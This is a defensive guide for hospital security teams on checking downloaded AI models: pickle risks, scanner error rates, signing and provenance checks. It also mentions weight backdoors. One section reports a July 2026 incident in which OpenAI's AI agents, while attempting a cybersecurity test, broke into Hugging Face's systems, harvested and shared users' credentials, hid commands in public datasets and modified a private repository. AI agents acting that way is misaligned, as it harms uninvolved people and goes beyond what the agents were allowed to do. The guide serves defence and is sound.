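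Sandboxes vary in strength. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs but shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let hostile code escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is usually the better choice for an unknown file.

### Code and data that arrive with safe weights

Some models need Python code that their publisher ships in the same repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user sets an option named `trust_remote_code`. The code then runs with the user's access rights, whatever format the weights are in. By default, the library fetches the repository's latest version, so a publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, can change the code after the hospital has reviewed it. If the hospital needs the model, it should read the code and then set the library to load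 only the version it reviewed.

Configuration files in MONAI packages can also cause code to run. vuln.today lists a flaw, dated September 27, 2026 and scored 8.5, that lets an attacker's package run code when MONAI 1.6.0 or earlier loads it. Several other September entries on that page seem to repeat older advisories under new numbers, and the page gives conflicting information about the 2025 fix, so AppSec should check this entry against the project's own advisories. Until then, it should not assume that 1.6.0 makes an unknown package safe to load.

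Another flaw affected MONAI's connection to nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation tool. SecureLayer7's *MONAI nnUNetV2Runner OS Command Injection via dataset_name_or_id* explains that MONAI inserted values from a settings file into an operating-system command without checking them, so someone who controlled the file could add their own commands. A reviewer who looked only at the model's weights would have missed the flaw.

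Programs that read data-only formats can also have bugs. In 2024, researchers at Databricks reported memory errors in the GGML library's reader for GGUF files, which a malformed file could trigger. Such bugs are usually harder to exploit than a pickle, where running code is a normal feature, and updating the reader fixes them. CVE-2025-1550, a vulnerability in the machine-learning framework Keras, allowed the configuration inside a model file to run code even in safe mode, until version 3.9 fixed it.

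Training data can contain pickles too. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays of numbers, can store Python objects in its `.npy` and `.npz` files by pickling them. NumPy has refused to load such objects by default since 2019, but MONAI's array reader turned that protection off and gave users no way to turn it back on. According to the advisory that Kodem reproduces in *GHSA-WG9G-W2J2-8PGR*, MONAI chose this reader automatically for any file with one of those extensions. A researcher who loaded a shared set of organ outlines through MONAI's standard functions could therefore have run hidden code without opening a model. The developers had already made checkpoint loading safer and used NumPy's safe default elsewhere in the library, but they missed this reader until version 1.6.0. Researchers whose older arrays contain Python objects will now get an error unless they allow pickled objects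 for those files.

### What to do with an arriving file

A hospital can use the following procedure when it receives a model from a hub, a research partner or a vendor. A scanner can add evidence at step 3 but does not replace the later steps.

1. Save the file in a storage area that no clinical or research program reads from. Record its source, version and hash, and don't open it yet.
2. Check whether the publisher offers the same model in safetensors. If so, use that copy and discard the pickle.
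3. List the contents of any archive without loading them. Look for pickles, Python files, configuration files and NumPy arrays, and go by what each file contains, not by its extension.
4. If the weights are in a data-only format, open them with a current version of the library that reads it.
5. If the weights are in a pickle, load them with PyTorch's weights-only setting, using a current release, on an isolated machine. If that works, save the tensors as safetensors and use the new copy from then on.
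6. If loading fails, find out which function the file asked for. AppSec can permit a single function if it comes from a well-known library and does nothing except rebuild data. Otherwise, convert the file in isolation, run it permanently in a sandbox or choose another model.
7. Read any Python code and configuration files before running them, and fix the reviewed version. If nobody has time to read the code, don't run it outside a sandbox.
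8. Open arrays with pickle support turned off.
9. Record the original file's hash, the converted file's hash and the decision in the AIBOM.

In case B, the engineer's checkpoint would reach step 5. If it loads with the setting on, the hospital can fine-tune again from the converted copy. The original load may still have been unsafe, so AppSec also needs to find out which versions of PyTorch and MONAI the workstation had at the time and which function the engineer called. If the engineer loaded the checkpoint with MONAI 1.5.0 or earlier, or with PyTorch 2.5.1 or earlier, AppSec should treat the workstation as possibly compromised.

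## Choosing a model scanner and interpreting its results

The engineer in case B could have run a free model scanner on the checkpoint in about a second. They would have needed to read the result carefully, because most alerts are false and a clean result covers only what the scanner looks for.

### How a scanner reads a file

The scanner first finds the part of the file that can contain code. In a PyTorch checkpoint, this is the pickle inside the ZIP archive. The scanner then lists the pickle's instructions without running them. Python's `pickletools` module can do this, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes how the site uses it on uploaded files. Finally, the scanner identifies the functions and classes that the pickle would import and compares their names with a list.

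Suppose a checkpoint imports three things:

| Import | What it does | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2` | Rebuilds a tensor from stored numbers | No alert |
| `collections.OrderedDict` | Keeps the layers in order | No alert |
| `builtins.getattr` | Fetches part of an object by name | Alert |

Scanners flag `getattr` because an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but YOLO models also use it to fetch the function that processes an image. The import has the same name in both cases, so a scanner that checks only names cannot tell them apart.

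A scanner with a denylist flags only the functions on its list, while one with an allowlist flags everything except the functions on its list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains that denylists are weak because a complete one would have to cover the dangerous functions in virtually every Python library. Allowlists, like restricted loaders, stop harmless models that use an unusual library.

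### PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling

Three free tools appear in most comparisons. All of them run on the hospital's own computers.

| | PickleScan | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Both kinds | Denylist | Allowlist |
| Formats | Pickles, including those in ZIP archives; NumPy `.npy` files if NumPy is installed | Pickle and its relatives, Keras, TensorFlow SavedModel | Pickles and PyTorch files |
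| Report | Names each dangerous import | Ranks findings from low to critical | Gives a severity and the reason for it |
| Signals to a script | Clean, malware found, scan failed | Clean, problem found, scan failed, no supported files, wrong options | Raises an error on an unsafe file |

The *picklescan* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows a sample finding for a model that imports `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. According to its documentation, Protect AI's *ModelScan* needs extra packages to read TensorFlow and H5 files and has an option to list every file it skipped.

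Fickling can also translate a pickle into readable Python and trace its instructions without running them, which makes it useful for investigating another tool's alert. PyPI's *Fickling* describes a separate setting for machine-learning files, which blocks any import outside a list of ML functions that the developers consider safe. Users can add to the list. Trail of Bits, the security company that makes Fickling, built it from 3,000 pickles in popular Hugging Face repositories. In the company's own test, the setting caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones, but the company had made the malicious files by inserting hostile code into clean ones.

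ModelAudit, a newer open-source tool, covers more than 40 formats, according to *Open Sourcing ModelAudit* by its developer, Promptfoo. Its reports can go straight into the code-scanning pages of GitHub and GitLab.

### Scanning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans files each time someone changes a repository, so each result applies only to the version scanned. It uses ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and PickleScan, which it helped develop. The company acknowledges that ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks and that its own import scan is "not 100% foolproof".

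Several security companies add their own scan results to Hugging Face. Protect AI's commercial product, Guardian, scans files in public repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. JFrog, which sells software-supply-chain tools, also scans them. VirusTotal (2025), which collects verdicts from many antivirus engines, announced in October 2025 that its results would appear on file pages. Cisco has announced that it will scan every public file uploaded to the site.

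*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the site then shows the most severe label from any of its scanners. One false alarm can therefore decide the label. A missing label can also mislead, because the scan may not have started, may still be running or may have failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. PickleScan's "not a pickle" result for a `.keras` file means only that PickleScan did not assess it.

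### Commercial products

Guardian and JFrog's scanner differ mainly in how they treat code that may be harmless. Guardian flags any file that can run code, whatever the code does, because an attacker can disguise hostile code as something ordinary. JFrog's scanner looks for code that runs when a model loads, extracts it and tries to determine its purpose. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* acknowledges that the scanner's verdicts can be stricter or more lenient than Hugging Face's labels. The two products will probably give different results for many harmless files, so a difference between them is weak evidence of an attack.

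JFrog (2025) claims that more than 96% of the models Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false positives. JFrog sells a competing scanner and did the analysis itself. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, JFrog's scanner caught the malicious Keras models with Lambda layers, which hold custom Python code, but it also labelled harmless ones "Unsafe", while Guardian gave those a milder warning.

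Before buying a scanner, a hospital should also check which model sources it covers. JFrog's documentation describes scanning models on Hugging Face, so a hospital should ask whether the product would also scan a file that a vendor sends directly. Guardian's makers advertise a feature that enforces the customer's rules on Hugging Face models before they are downloaded. Jiang (2025) announced a similar service from Socket, another supply-chain security company, but described its support for Hugging Face as experimental.

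### How common pickles and malicious models are

Qin and colleagues' October 2026 preprint on DITTO, a new scanner, reports that 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories contained pickles. All were created between July 2025 and June 2026, and each had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Those 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle-based model files, of which 685 (about 7%) had no Hugging Face scan result. One of the unscanned files, from IBM, had 2.6 million downloads a month.

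Pickle is more common than safetensors by number of uploads. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) cites more than 1.3 million pickle-based files uploaded to Hugging Face over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. Some of the pickle files are not weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library saves training settings in a pickle named `training_args.bin`, so a repository with safetensors weights may still contain a pickle.

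Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many models are malicious. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The product that flagged these issues treats all code as a risk, so most may be harmless. Confirmed finds are far fewer, and they don't show what share of models is malicious. Ohayon and colleagues collected 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, and the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models there, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

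Qin and colleagues manually inspected all 685 unscanned pickles and the 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and found nothing malicious. They did not inspect the 5,840 files labelled "safe" or the 2,998 labelled "caution". About a third of the scanned files carried a "caution" label, so users probably learn to ignore it.

### The DITTO study

DITTO opens a file with the same framework a user would, but intercepts the pickle before any of it runs. It steps through the instructions and records each risky import or call as a placeholder instead of executing it. It then discards the routine steps, which cuts the average record from about 255,000 tokens (the units of text a language model reads) to about 28,000. A large language model reads the remaining record and judges whether the file is malicious. This lets DITTO pass a YOLO model that uses `getattr` to fetch its own image-processing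 function.

Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with the three open tools on PickleBench, their benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious models. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls as false alerts or misses increase. It equals 2C / (2C + false alerts + misses), where C is the number of malicious files caught.

| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
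|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

Each tool's error rate excludes any files it could not scan, including malicious ones. Fickling's 99.5% seems to come from its default allowlist of a few basic Python types, not from its setting for machine-learning files.

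DITTO's result is promising, but the same team built the tool and the benchmark. Two of the malicious files use a type of attack the team discovered, and the team removed one file from an earlier malicious collection after deciding it was harmless. The benign files aren't typical either, because most of them lack a Hugging Face scan result. Another team would need to test DITTO on new files before a hospital could rely on the 0.7%.

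DITTO's verdict also depends on which language model it uses. The default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 20 false alerts over three runs, and in seven of them its conclusion contradicted its reasoning. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no harm. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. By default, DITTO sends part of each file's record to an outside service, so a hospital would have to check whether a vendor's contract allows that.

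### Why published error rates disagree

Other studies give very different figures for the same tools. *PickleBall* (2025) tested ModelScan on 252 benign and 84 malicious models. Ohayon and colleagues tested all three tools on nearly the same collection and on their own set of 727 files from Hugging Face. Each cell below gives the share of benign files flagged, then the share of malicious files missed.

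| Test | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, PickleBench | 4.9%, 8.4% | 28.7%, 0% | 99.5%, 1.2% |
| *PickleBall*, its own collection | 6.3%, 10.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ohayon and colleagues, the *PickleBall* collection | 100%, 0% | 7.5%, 2.8% | 42.9%, 11.8% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, their own collection | 100%, 0% | 100%, 2.5% | 14.3%, 42.9% |

In two tests on nearly the same collection of files, ModelScan flagged 6.3% of the benign files in one and all of them in the other. Ohayon and colleagues counted any reported issue as a detection, and a different version or setting may explain the rest of the difference. A published error rate applies to a particular combination of tool, settings, files and rule for what counts as an alert, so a hospital that changes any of these should expect a different rate.

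Ohayon and colleagues' own scanner, SafePickle, is also sensitive to where the files come from. It learns from the proportions of different instructions in a file. It flagged about 3% of benign files from the collection it had learned from, and about 39% of those from *PickleBall*.

Ordinary antivirus tools were more consistently poor. ClamAV caught 3.8% of the malicious files in Ohayon and colleagues' own collection, and VirusTotal hash lookups caught 7.7%. A hash lookup shows only whether someone has already submitted that exact file, so it is little help with a new one.

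### What an alert means

Most downloaded models are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alerts than real ones. The share of alerts that are real is

(m × d) ÷ (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

where m is the share of files that are malicious, d is the share of malicious files the scanner catches, and f is the share of harmless files it flags. Assume that 1 file in 1,000 is malicious and that the scanner misses none. For f, take the 25.1% of benign files that PickleScan flagged in Qin and colleagues' first test, on 706 files, and DITTO's 0.7%. For 100,000 files, the results are:

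| | f = 25.1% | f = 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless files flagged | 25,075 | 699 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.4% | 12.5% |

About 1 in 250 of the first scanner's alerts is real, compared with 1 in 8 of the second's. At ModelScan's benchmark rates, about 1.8% of alerts would be real. These figures depend heavily on the assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000, only about 1.4% of the second scanner's alerts would be real.

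A hospital that brings in 200 files a year would see about 50 false alerts from the first scanner and one or two from the second. On the same assumption, it would receive a malicious file about once every five years. Staff who have dismissed 250 false alerts in that time may well dismiss the real one too, so a high false-positive rate can lead to missed malicious files even if the scanner flags every one.

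### What a clean result means

A clean result lowers the chance that a file is malicious but does not rule it out. If 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, a clean result from a scanner with ModelScan's benchmark rates lowers the chance to about 1 in 11,000. This estimate holds only if future attacks resemble those in the benchmark. Researchers have crafted malicious files that passed existing scanners. An attacker can also run the free tools before uploading, so a clean result reduces the chance by less than this estimate when the attacker is careful.

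A scanner with a perfect score on a small test may still miss malicious models. DITTO caught all 92 in its test, but a scanner with a true miss rate of 3% would do the same about 6% of the time (0.97^92 ≈ 0.06). The 95% upper confidence limit on DITTO's miss rate is about 3.2%.

A hospital should refuse any file its scanner cannot read, because that file has not passed the scan. Of the 92 malicious files in a benchmark, ModelScan missed seven, which were 8.4% of those it scanned. It must therefore have scanned about 83 and failed to scan the other nine. Refusing unreadable files would have cut the number of malicious files admitted from 16 to seven.

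Refusing unreadable files takes staff time. ModelScan also failed to read about 209 of the 959 harmless files. Including its false alerts, about 26% of the harmless files would have needed other handling, compared with about 29% for PickleScan. ModelScan's much lower false-positive rate would therefore have saved little work on this benchmark, although coverage may be better on the files a hospital normally downloads. A hospital that refuses a file can still use the model if the publisher has a safetensors copy or an engineer converts the file in isolation. Safetensors files need an exception to the rule of refusing unreadable files, because a pickle scanner may report them as unsupported. The safetensors library can check them instead.

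None of these tools can detect a backdoor stored in the weights, because a backdoored model can have exactly the same instructions as a sound one, with different weights. Finding one requires testing the model's behaviour. JFrog and Protect AI advertise detection of "architectural backdoors", but those are in the network's structure, which a scanner can read, rather than in its weights.

### Choosing a tool

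Because published figures vary so much, a hospital should run its own small trial before adopting a scanner.

1. List the file formats the hospital actually receives, including archives, NumPy arrays and Keras files. Rule out tools that do not read the common ones.
2. Collect about 100 models that staff already use or are likely to download, and scan them on an isolated machine with each candidate.
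3. Count the files that each tool flags, fails to read or skips. Estimate the staff time needed to deal with all three.
4. Include a few known test files. Hugging Face has an example repository, `mcpotato/42-eicar-street`, that triggers its scanners. JFrog cites a harmless file in `ScanMe/Models` that other scanners flag by mistake.
5. Check that the tool reports a failed scan differently from a clean one. ModelScan gives 0 for clean, 1 for a problem, 2 for a failure and 3 for no supported files. A script that blocks only on 1 would let failures and unsupported files through.
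6. Find out whether the tool sends files or extracts to an outside service.
7. Check how often the developers update it. PickleScan had five releases between January 9 and March 2, 2026, according to piwheels' *picklescan*. A copy from the previous year would have an older list of dangerous functions.

A second scanner helps most if it works differently from the first, because two tools with similar denylists will tend to miss the same files. PickleScan and Fickling's setting for machine-learning files would be a reasonable free combination. The hospital would have to handle alerts from both, and it should test the combination in the same way, since the only figures for the Fickling setting come from Fickling's makers.

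In case A, the hospital may not be able to scan the vendor's files. It can ask which scanner and version the vendor used, when the vendor ran the scan, and whether it covered the original checkpoint or only the finished product. A scan of the finished product does not show whether the original checkpoint ran hostile code on the vendor's computers two years ago.

### Triaging an alert

The aim is to find out what the flagged function does in this particular file.

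1. Leave the file in isolation. Add the scanner's version and the exact finding to its record.
2. Check whether the hospital needs the flagged file. It can normally run a model without `training_args.bin`, for example, so it can delete that file.
3. Check whether the finding is about the file or about the software that would load it. ModelAudit's sample report includes a warning about CVE-2025-32434, which is a flaw in old versions of PyTorch.
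4. Use Fickling to translate the pickle into Python, and find the line that uses the flagged import. Compare it with the table below.
5. If the purpose is still unclear, ask the publisher. Do not treat agreement between scanners as confirmation. All three open tools flagged every one of the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe".
6. Clear the file, refuse it or send it for conversion in isolation, and record the reason. Clear only that file's hash, because another model may use the same function to do harm.

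| Finding | Common harmless use | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| `getattr` | Fetching a model's own functions or fixed training settings | It reaches into a module that handles files, networks or system commands |
| `functools.partial` | Preparing the functions that build a model's layers | It wraps a function unrelated to the model |
| Keras Lambda layer | A custom calculation | The code opens files or contacts a server |
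| `eval` or `exec` | Rare in a model file | Its presence, unless the publisher can explain it and AppSec has read the code it runs |

For case B, AppSec should scan the copy that the engineer originally downloaded, not a fresh one from the hub. If that copy triggers an `eval` alert, AppSec should treat the workstation as compromised until it knows what the code did. A clean result would be reassuring, but AppSec would still need to check the workstation's PyTorch and MONAI versions and look for unusual activity from the day the engineer loaded the file.

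## Verifying who made a model and that it has not been altered

A clean scan of the checkpoint in case B would not show whether the file came from the lab named on the hub page. The table lists five checks that help answer that question, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it proves | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's name | The file is under that account today | Someone else taking over the account or its name |
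| Pinned repository revision | Every download requests the same saved version | A bad file in that version, or a compromised hub |
| File hash | The hospital's copy is identical to the file behind the expected hash | An expected hash from a page the attacker controls |
| Signature | Whoever controls a named identity approved these exact files | Theft of that identity's login or key, or a bad file that the publisher signed |
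| Attestation about training | A named system reported making the model from listed inputs | Control of that system, or bad inputs |

### Names and re-registered accounts

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and model name, as in `example-lab/abdomen-ct-seg`. When an author deletes their account, someone else can register the same username, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*. If the new owner also creates a model with the same name, any program that still requests that model receives the new owner's file.

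Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, calls this "model namespace reuse" and warns that transferred models carry the same risk. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the team demonstrated the method. Unit 42 informed Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but said when it published its findings that the core problem remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

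This could happen to the vendor in case A if it rebuilds its triage product with a script that downloads the checkpoint by name, and the checkpoint's author has closed their account in the past two years. The new build could start from a stranger's file, and the vendor's engineers might see only a successful download.

An attacker who finds a leaked access token with write permission can also upload files through the owner's real account. On Hugging Face, a member with write permission can change any of an organisation's models, as *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) points out, so one careless member can put them all at risk.

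### Pinned revisions and hashes

Each saved version of a Hugging Face repository has an identifier, which the version-control program Git computes from the files and their history. Pinning means requesting a version by its identifier instead of requesting the latest one. A label such as "main" or "v1.0" is not a pin, because the publisher can move it to a different version. If a stranger re-registers the account, the new repository will not contain the old version, so a pinned download will normally fail and alert the hospital to the change.

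A pinned download still relies on the hub to send the right files. Hospital staff can check each file themselves by using a standard tool to compute its SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters, and comparing it with the publisher's. There is no known practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

An attacker who controls a repository can replace both the model and the hash printed beside it. The hospital should therefore look for the expected hash elsewhere, such as in the publisher's paper or website. If the publisher has not released one, the hospital can record the hash of the first copy it downloads. Comparing later copies with that hash will reveal any change, but not whether the first copy was already bad.

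Hospitals that keep their own mirror of downloaded models should also check the hashes of the files the mirror delivers. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 security incident describes AI agents that planted a hostile container image in the company's internal software cache under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

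The same agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13 while trying to solve an OpenAI cybersecurity test. A hospital with independent hashes for its models could check for itself whether they had been altered, while others had to rely on the two companies' investigations.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). The company also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. It released a fuller timeline on July 27. According to a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the timeline confirms access to five datasets of solutions to security challenges and reports that customer-facing models, datasets and packages were unaffected.

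OpenAI's report adds three details that bear on integrity:

- On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and shared the credentials with other agents.
- Agents used public dataset repositories to pass commands and to store data they had taken.
- On July 13, agents modified one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request ended without a merge, release or deployment.

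These details do not fit easily with parts of Hugging Face's account. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, but OpenAI describes a modified repository and a branch that someone later deleted. The review may have covered only what remained after the deletion. Agents also wrote to public dataset repositories, although adding files there for storage is different from altering training records. The commentary *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the finding that no unauthorised package shipped does not mean the agents lacked write access.

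Neither company describes any change to published weights, and the agents were looking for test answers, so they had little reason to alter a medical model. The hosted models were probably intact, but the evidence comes mostly from Hugging Face's own investigation. A hospital that downloaded a model between July 10 and July 13 can ask the publisher to confirm the model's hash. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. This applies to any hospital staff with accounts there.

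An attacker with one of those 14 credentials could have uploaded a new file under a real publisher's name and posted a matching hash beside it. A signature made with a separate login would have been harder to fake.

### Signing a model, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification. Model publishers can follow it using Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing tool that Sigstore built with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, an AI security company. The publisher carries out the first five steps below, and the hospital the last.

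1. **Hash every file.** The tool computes a hash for each file in the model's folder, including configuration and code. It skips Git's own files.
2. **List the hashes in a manifest.** Each entry in the manifest gives a file's path and its hash, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.
3. **Establish the signer's identity.** In the simplest method, the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that identity. The certificate soon expires, so the publisher has no long-term key to lose.
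4. **Sign the manifest.** One signature covers the whole list. The tool saves it in a separate file, usually `model.sig`, and leaves the model's files as they were.
5. **Record the signing event.** Sigstore adds an entry to a public log designed so that nobody can secretly change it. The entry helps show that the signature dates from when the certificate was valid. Publishers can also search the log for signatures they did not make.
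6. **Verify before use.** The hospital enters the identity and login provider it expects. The tool checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes of the local files and compares them with the manifest, as PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* describes.

OMS also accepts ordinary keys and an organisation's own certificates. A hospital that signs its in-house models may prefer one of these, or a private copy of Sigstore, because Sigstore's public log could reveal staff email addresses and release dates. If it uses its own keys, it has to store them securely.

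Anyone can sign a malicious model under their own name and produce a valid signature, so the hospital needs to check that the signer is the one it expects. It should get the expected identity from outside the repository, as with the expected hash, and enter it exactly. IBM's instructions for checking its signed models give the signer's address in lower case in the text but with capitals in the command. A tool that requires an exact match would accept only one of these two forms.

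A valid signature on a poisoned model proves only who signed it. A signed pickle can still run code, so staff should scan and load it as carefully as an unsigned one.

### Verifying the checkpoint in case B

Suppose that the lab in case B signs its current release, and that the engineer kept the original download. AppSec copies the download to an isolated machine, adds the lab's signature file and runs the check:

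```
model_signing verify abdomen-ct-seg \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "$EXPECTED_IDENTITY" \
  --identity_provider "$EXPECTED_PROVIDER"
```

The signature is valid and the identity is correct, but the check fails because one file does not match the manifest:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the engineer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| `model.pt` | 7b20...c3e1 | e83a...19d4 |
| `config.json` | 41fa...08d2 | 41fa...08d2 |
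| `README.md` | 9c6e...77b5 | 9c6e...77b5 |

The weights file is the one that differs. AppSec should not load it again or delete it, and should work through the likely explanations:

1. Check the file's size. Git repositories usually keep large files in separate storage, and an incomplete download can leave a short text file in place of the weights. IBM's instructions therefore tell users to fetch the large files first and make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any file.
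2. Check the version. The engineer downloaded revision `c41e9b2`, and the lab may have signed only a later one. AppSec can download `c41e9b2` again to the isolated machine and hash it. If the result is e83a...19d4, the engineer's copy matches what the hub now holds for that revision. It does not show that the lab made the file.
3. Ask the lab whether it recognises the hash, using contact details from its published paper or its own website. An attacker who controls the repository may have changed the contact details there.
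4. If the lab confirms the hash, record the confirmation. The safer course is still to fine-tune again from the signed release, since future warnings and fixes are more likely to refer to that version.
5. If the lab does not recognise the hash, treat the workstation and the fine-tuned model as compromised, and report the file to the hub.
6. If the lab does not reply, stop using the old checkpoint and start again from the signed release. The workstation still needs investigating, because nobody has explained the file that the engineer loaded on it.

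Other failures need different responses:

| Result | Possible harmless cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature, unexpected identity | The publisher changed the account it signs with | Refuse the file until the publisher confirms the change elsewhere |
| Extra file in the folder | A program left a temporary file there | Remove the file, after checking its contents, and run the check again |
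| No signature | Most publishers do not sign | Compare hashes, and record that nobody verified the signer |
| Signature missing from a later release | The publisher forgot | Ask the publisher before updating, because an attacker without the publisher's login could not have signed |

### Attestations about the training run

An attestation can show how a publisher made a model, which a signature does not. In-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software, gives attestations a common form. An in-toto statement contains a list of files and their hashes, called the subject, and a set of claims about them, called the predicate. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the signing project's GitHub page, ralphbean notes that model signatures, bills of materials and records of how a model was built can all take this form.

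Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework that defines what a build record should contain and how far a user can rely on it. SLSA's authors designed it for ordinary software, where a build turns source code into a program. For a model, the training run takes the place of the build. A record for the hospital's fine-tuning in case B might contain:

| Part of the record | Content in case B |
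|---|---|
| Subject | The fine-tuned model, hash 5d1f...a07c |
| Settings | The training script's revision and the number of passes through the data |
| Inputs | The original checkpoint, hash e83a...19d4; the hash of the hospital's scan collection; the software libraries |
| Builder | The hospital's training server |
| Run details | Start and finish times |

SLSA's build levels depend on who produces the record. Level 1 requires only that a record exists, so the engineer could have typed it by hand. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the job it runs, so that a hostile training script could not forge its own record. A model trained on the engineer's workstation would reach level 1 at most, so AppSec would have to move the training to a managed server to reach a higher level.

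Even a level 3 record would not show that the inputs were sound. If the checkpoint contained a backdoor, the record would still list the file's hash accurately. An outsider usually can't check the record by repeating the training, because small differences in how graphics processors round and order calculations lead to different weights. The hospital therefore has to trust whoever runs the training server.

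### Testing whether a model descends from its claimed base

If a model has no signed record, it may be possible to test a claim about its base model directly. The best test depends on what happened to the model after its developer trained it.

Converting a pickle to safetensors normally leaves the tensor values unchanged. AppSec can confirm this by loading both files on an isolated machine and checking that every tensor matches exactly.

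Quantisation changes a model's weights by storing them with fewer bits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The publisher signs the full-size weights, but someone else often makes the smaller file that people run. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this person can sign a backdoored file as easily as a faithful one. Users can instead quantise the original again and check that the result is identical to the distributed file. For ordinary software, the Debian project can already rebuild identical copies of more than 96% of its packages.

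Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files and kept the 198 that contained weights. None recorded everything needed to reproduce its files, mainly because GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings. Files with incomplete records may still be reproducible. In a trial on four repositories, the published details alone reproduced none of the common 4-bit files. After Liu and Tsai supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, a layer-by-layer recipe, seven of eight files matched exactly on Intel-type processors and five of eight on ARM processors.

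If an exact match is impossible, a verifier can measure whether the differences look accidental. In Liu and Tsai's tests, randomly scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion, could go undetected among ordinary differences. The measurement completely missed a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents words. One compiler setting produced identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality, but it is not the default in llama.cpp, the program usually used to make GGUF files.

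Fine-tuning is harder to test because nobody can predict exactly how it will change the weights. It usually changes them only a little, though, so a fine-tuned model should have weights close to those of its base, whereas two models trained separately from random starting points should not have similar weights. For case A, the vendor could compare its product with the hub checkpoint layer by layer. It would also need unrelated models of the same design to see how similar weights can be by chance. Heavy retraining could make a model hard to recognise even if it did come from the checkpoint.

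A close resemblance would support the vendor's claim about which base model it used, but it would not show that the vendor's model is safe. If an attacker added a backdoor to the genuine checkpoint by changing a few weights, the altered model would pass the same test.

### How many models carry signatures or records

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. A commit is a saved change to a repository, so this is a different kind of signing from OMS. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website's label to decide whether a signature was valid. A hospital could not have checked a signature independently either.

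There does not seem to be a current count of signed models, either overall or for medical models, but IBM signs its Granite language models, and HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting OMS. NVIDIA's catalogue carries MONAI's spleen model, so a hospital could check there for a signature before downloading the model from Hugging Face.

Records of how a model was made are also incomplete. Only 19 of the 198 repositories in Liu and Tsai's sample stated which release of llama.cpp produced the file, although 148 made the original weights and any calibration data available. These were popular language models, so the figures may not apply to medical-imaging models from small research groups.

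For most downloaded models, a hospital will probably have to make do with a pinned revision and a hash. It can still sign a model itself once AppSec has checked it, and set its clinical servers to run only models with that signature. This would stop anyone from replacing the approved file unnoticed, though it would not prove who made the model.

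## Testing models for poisoned training data and altered weights

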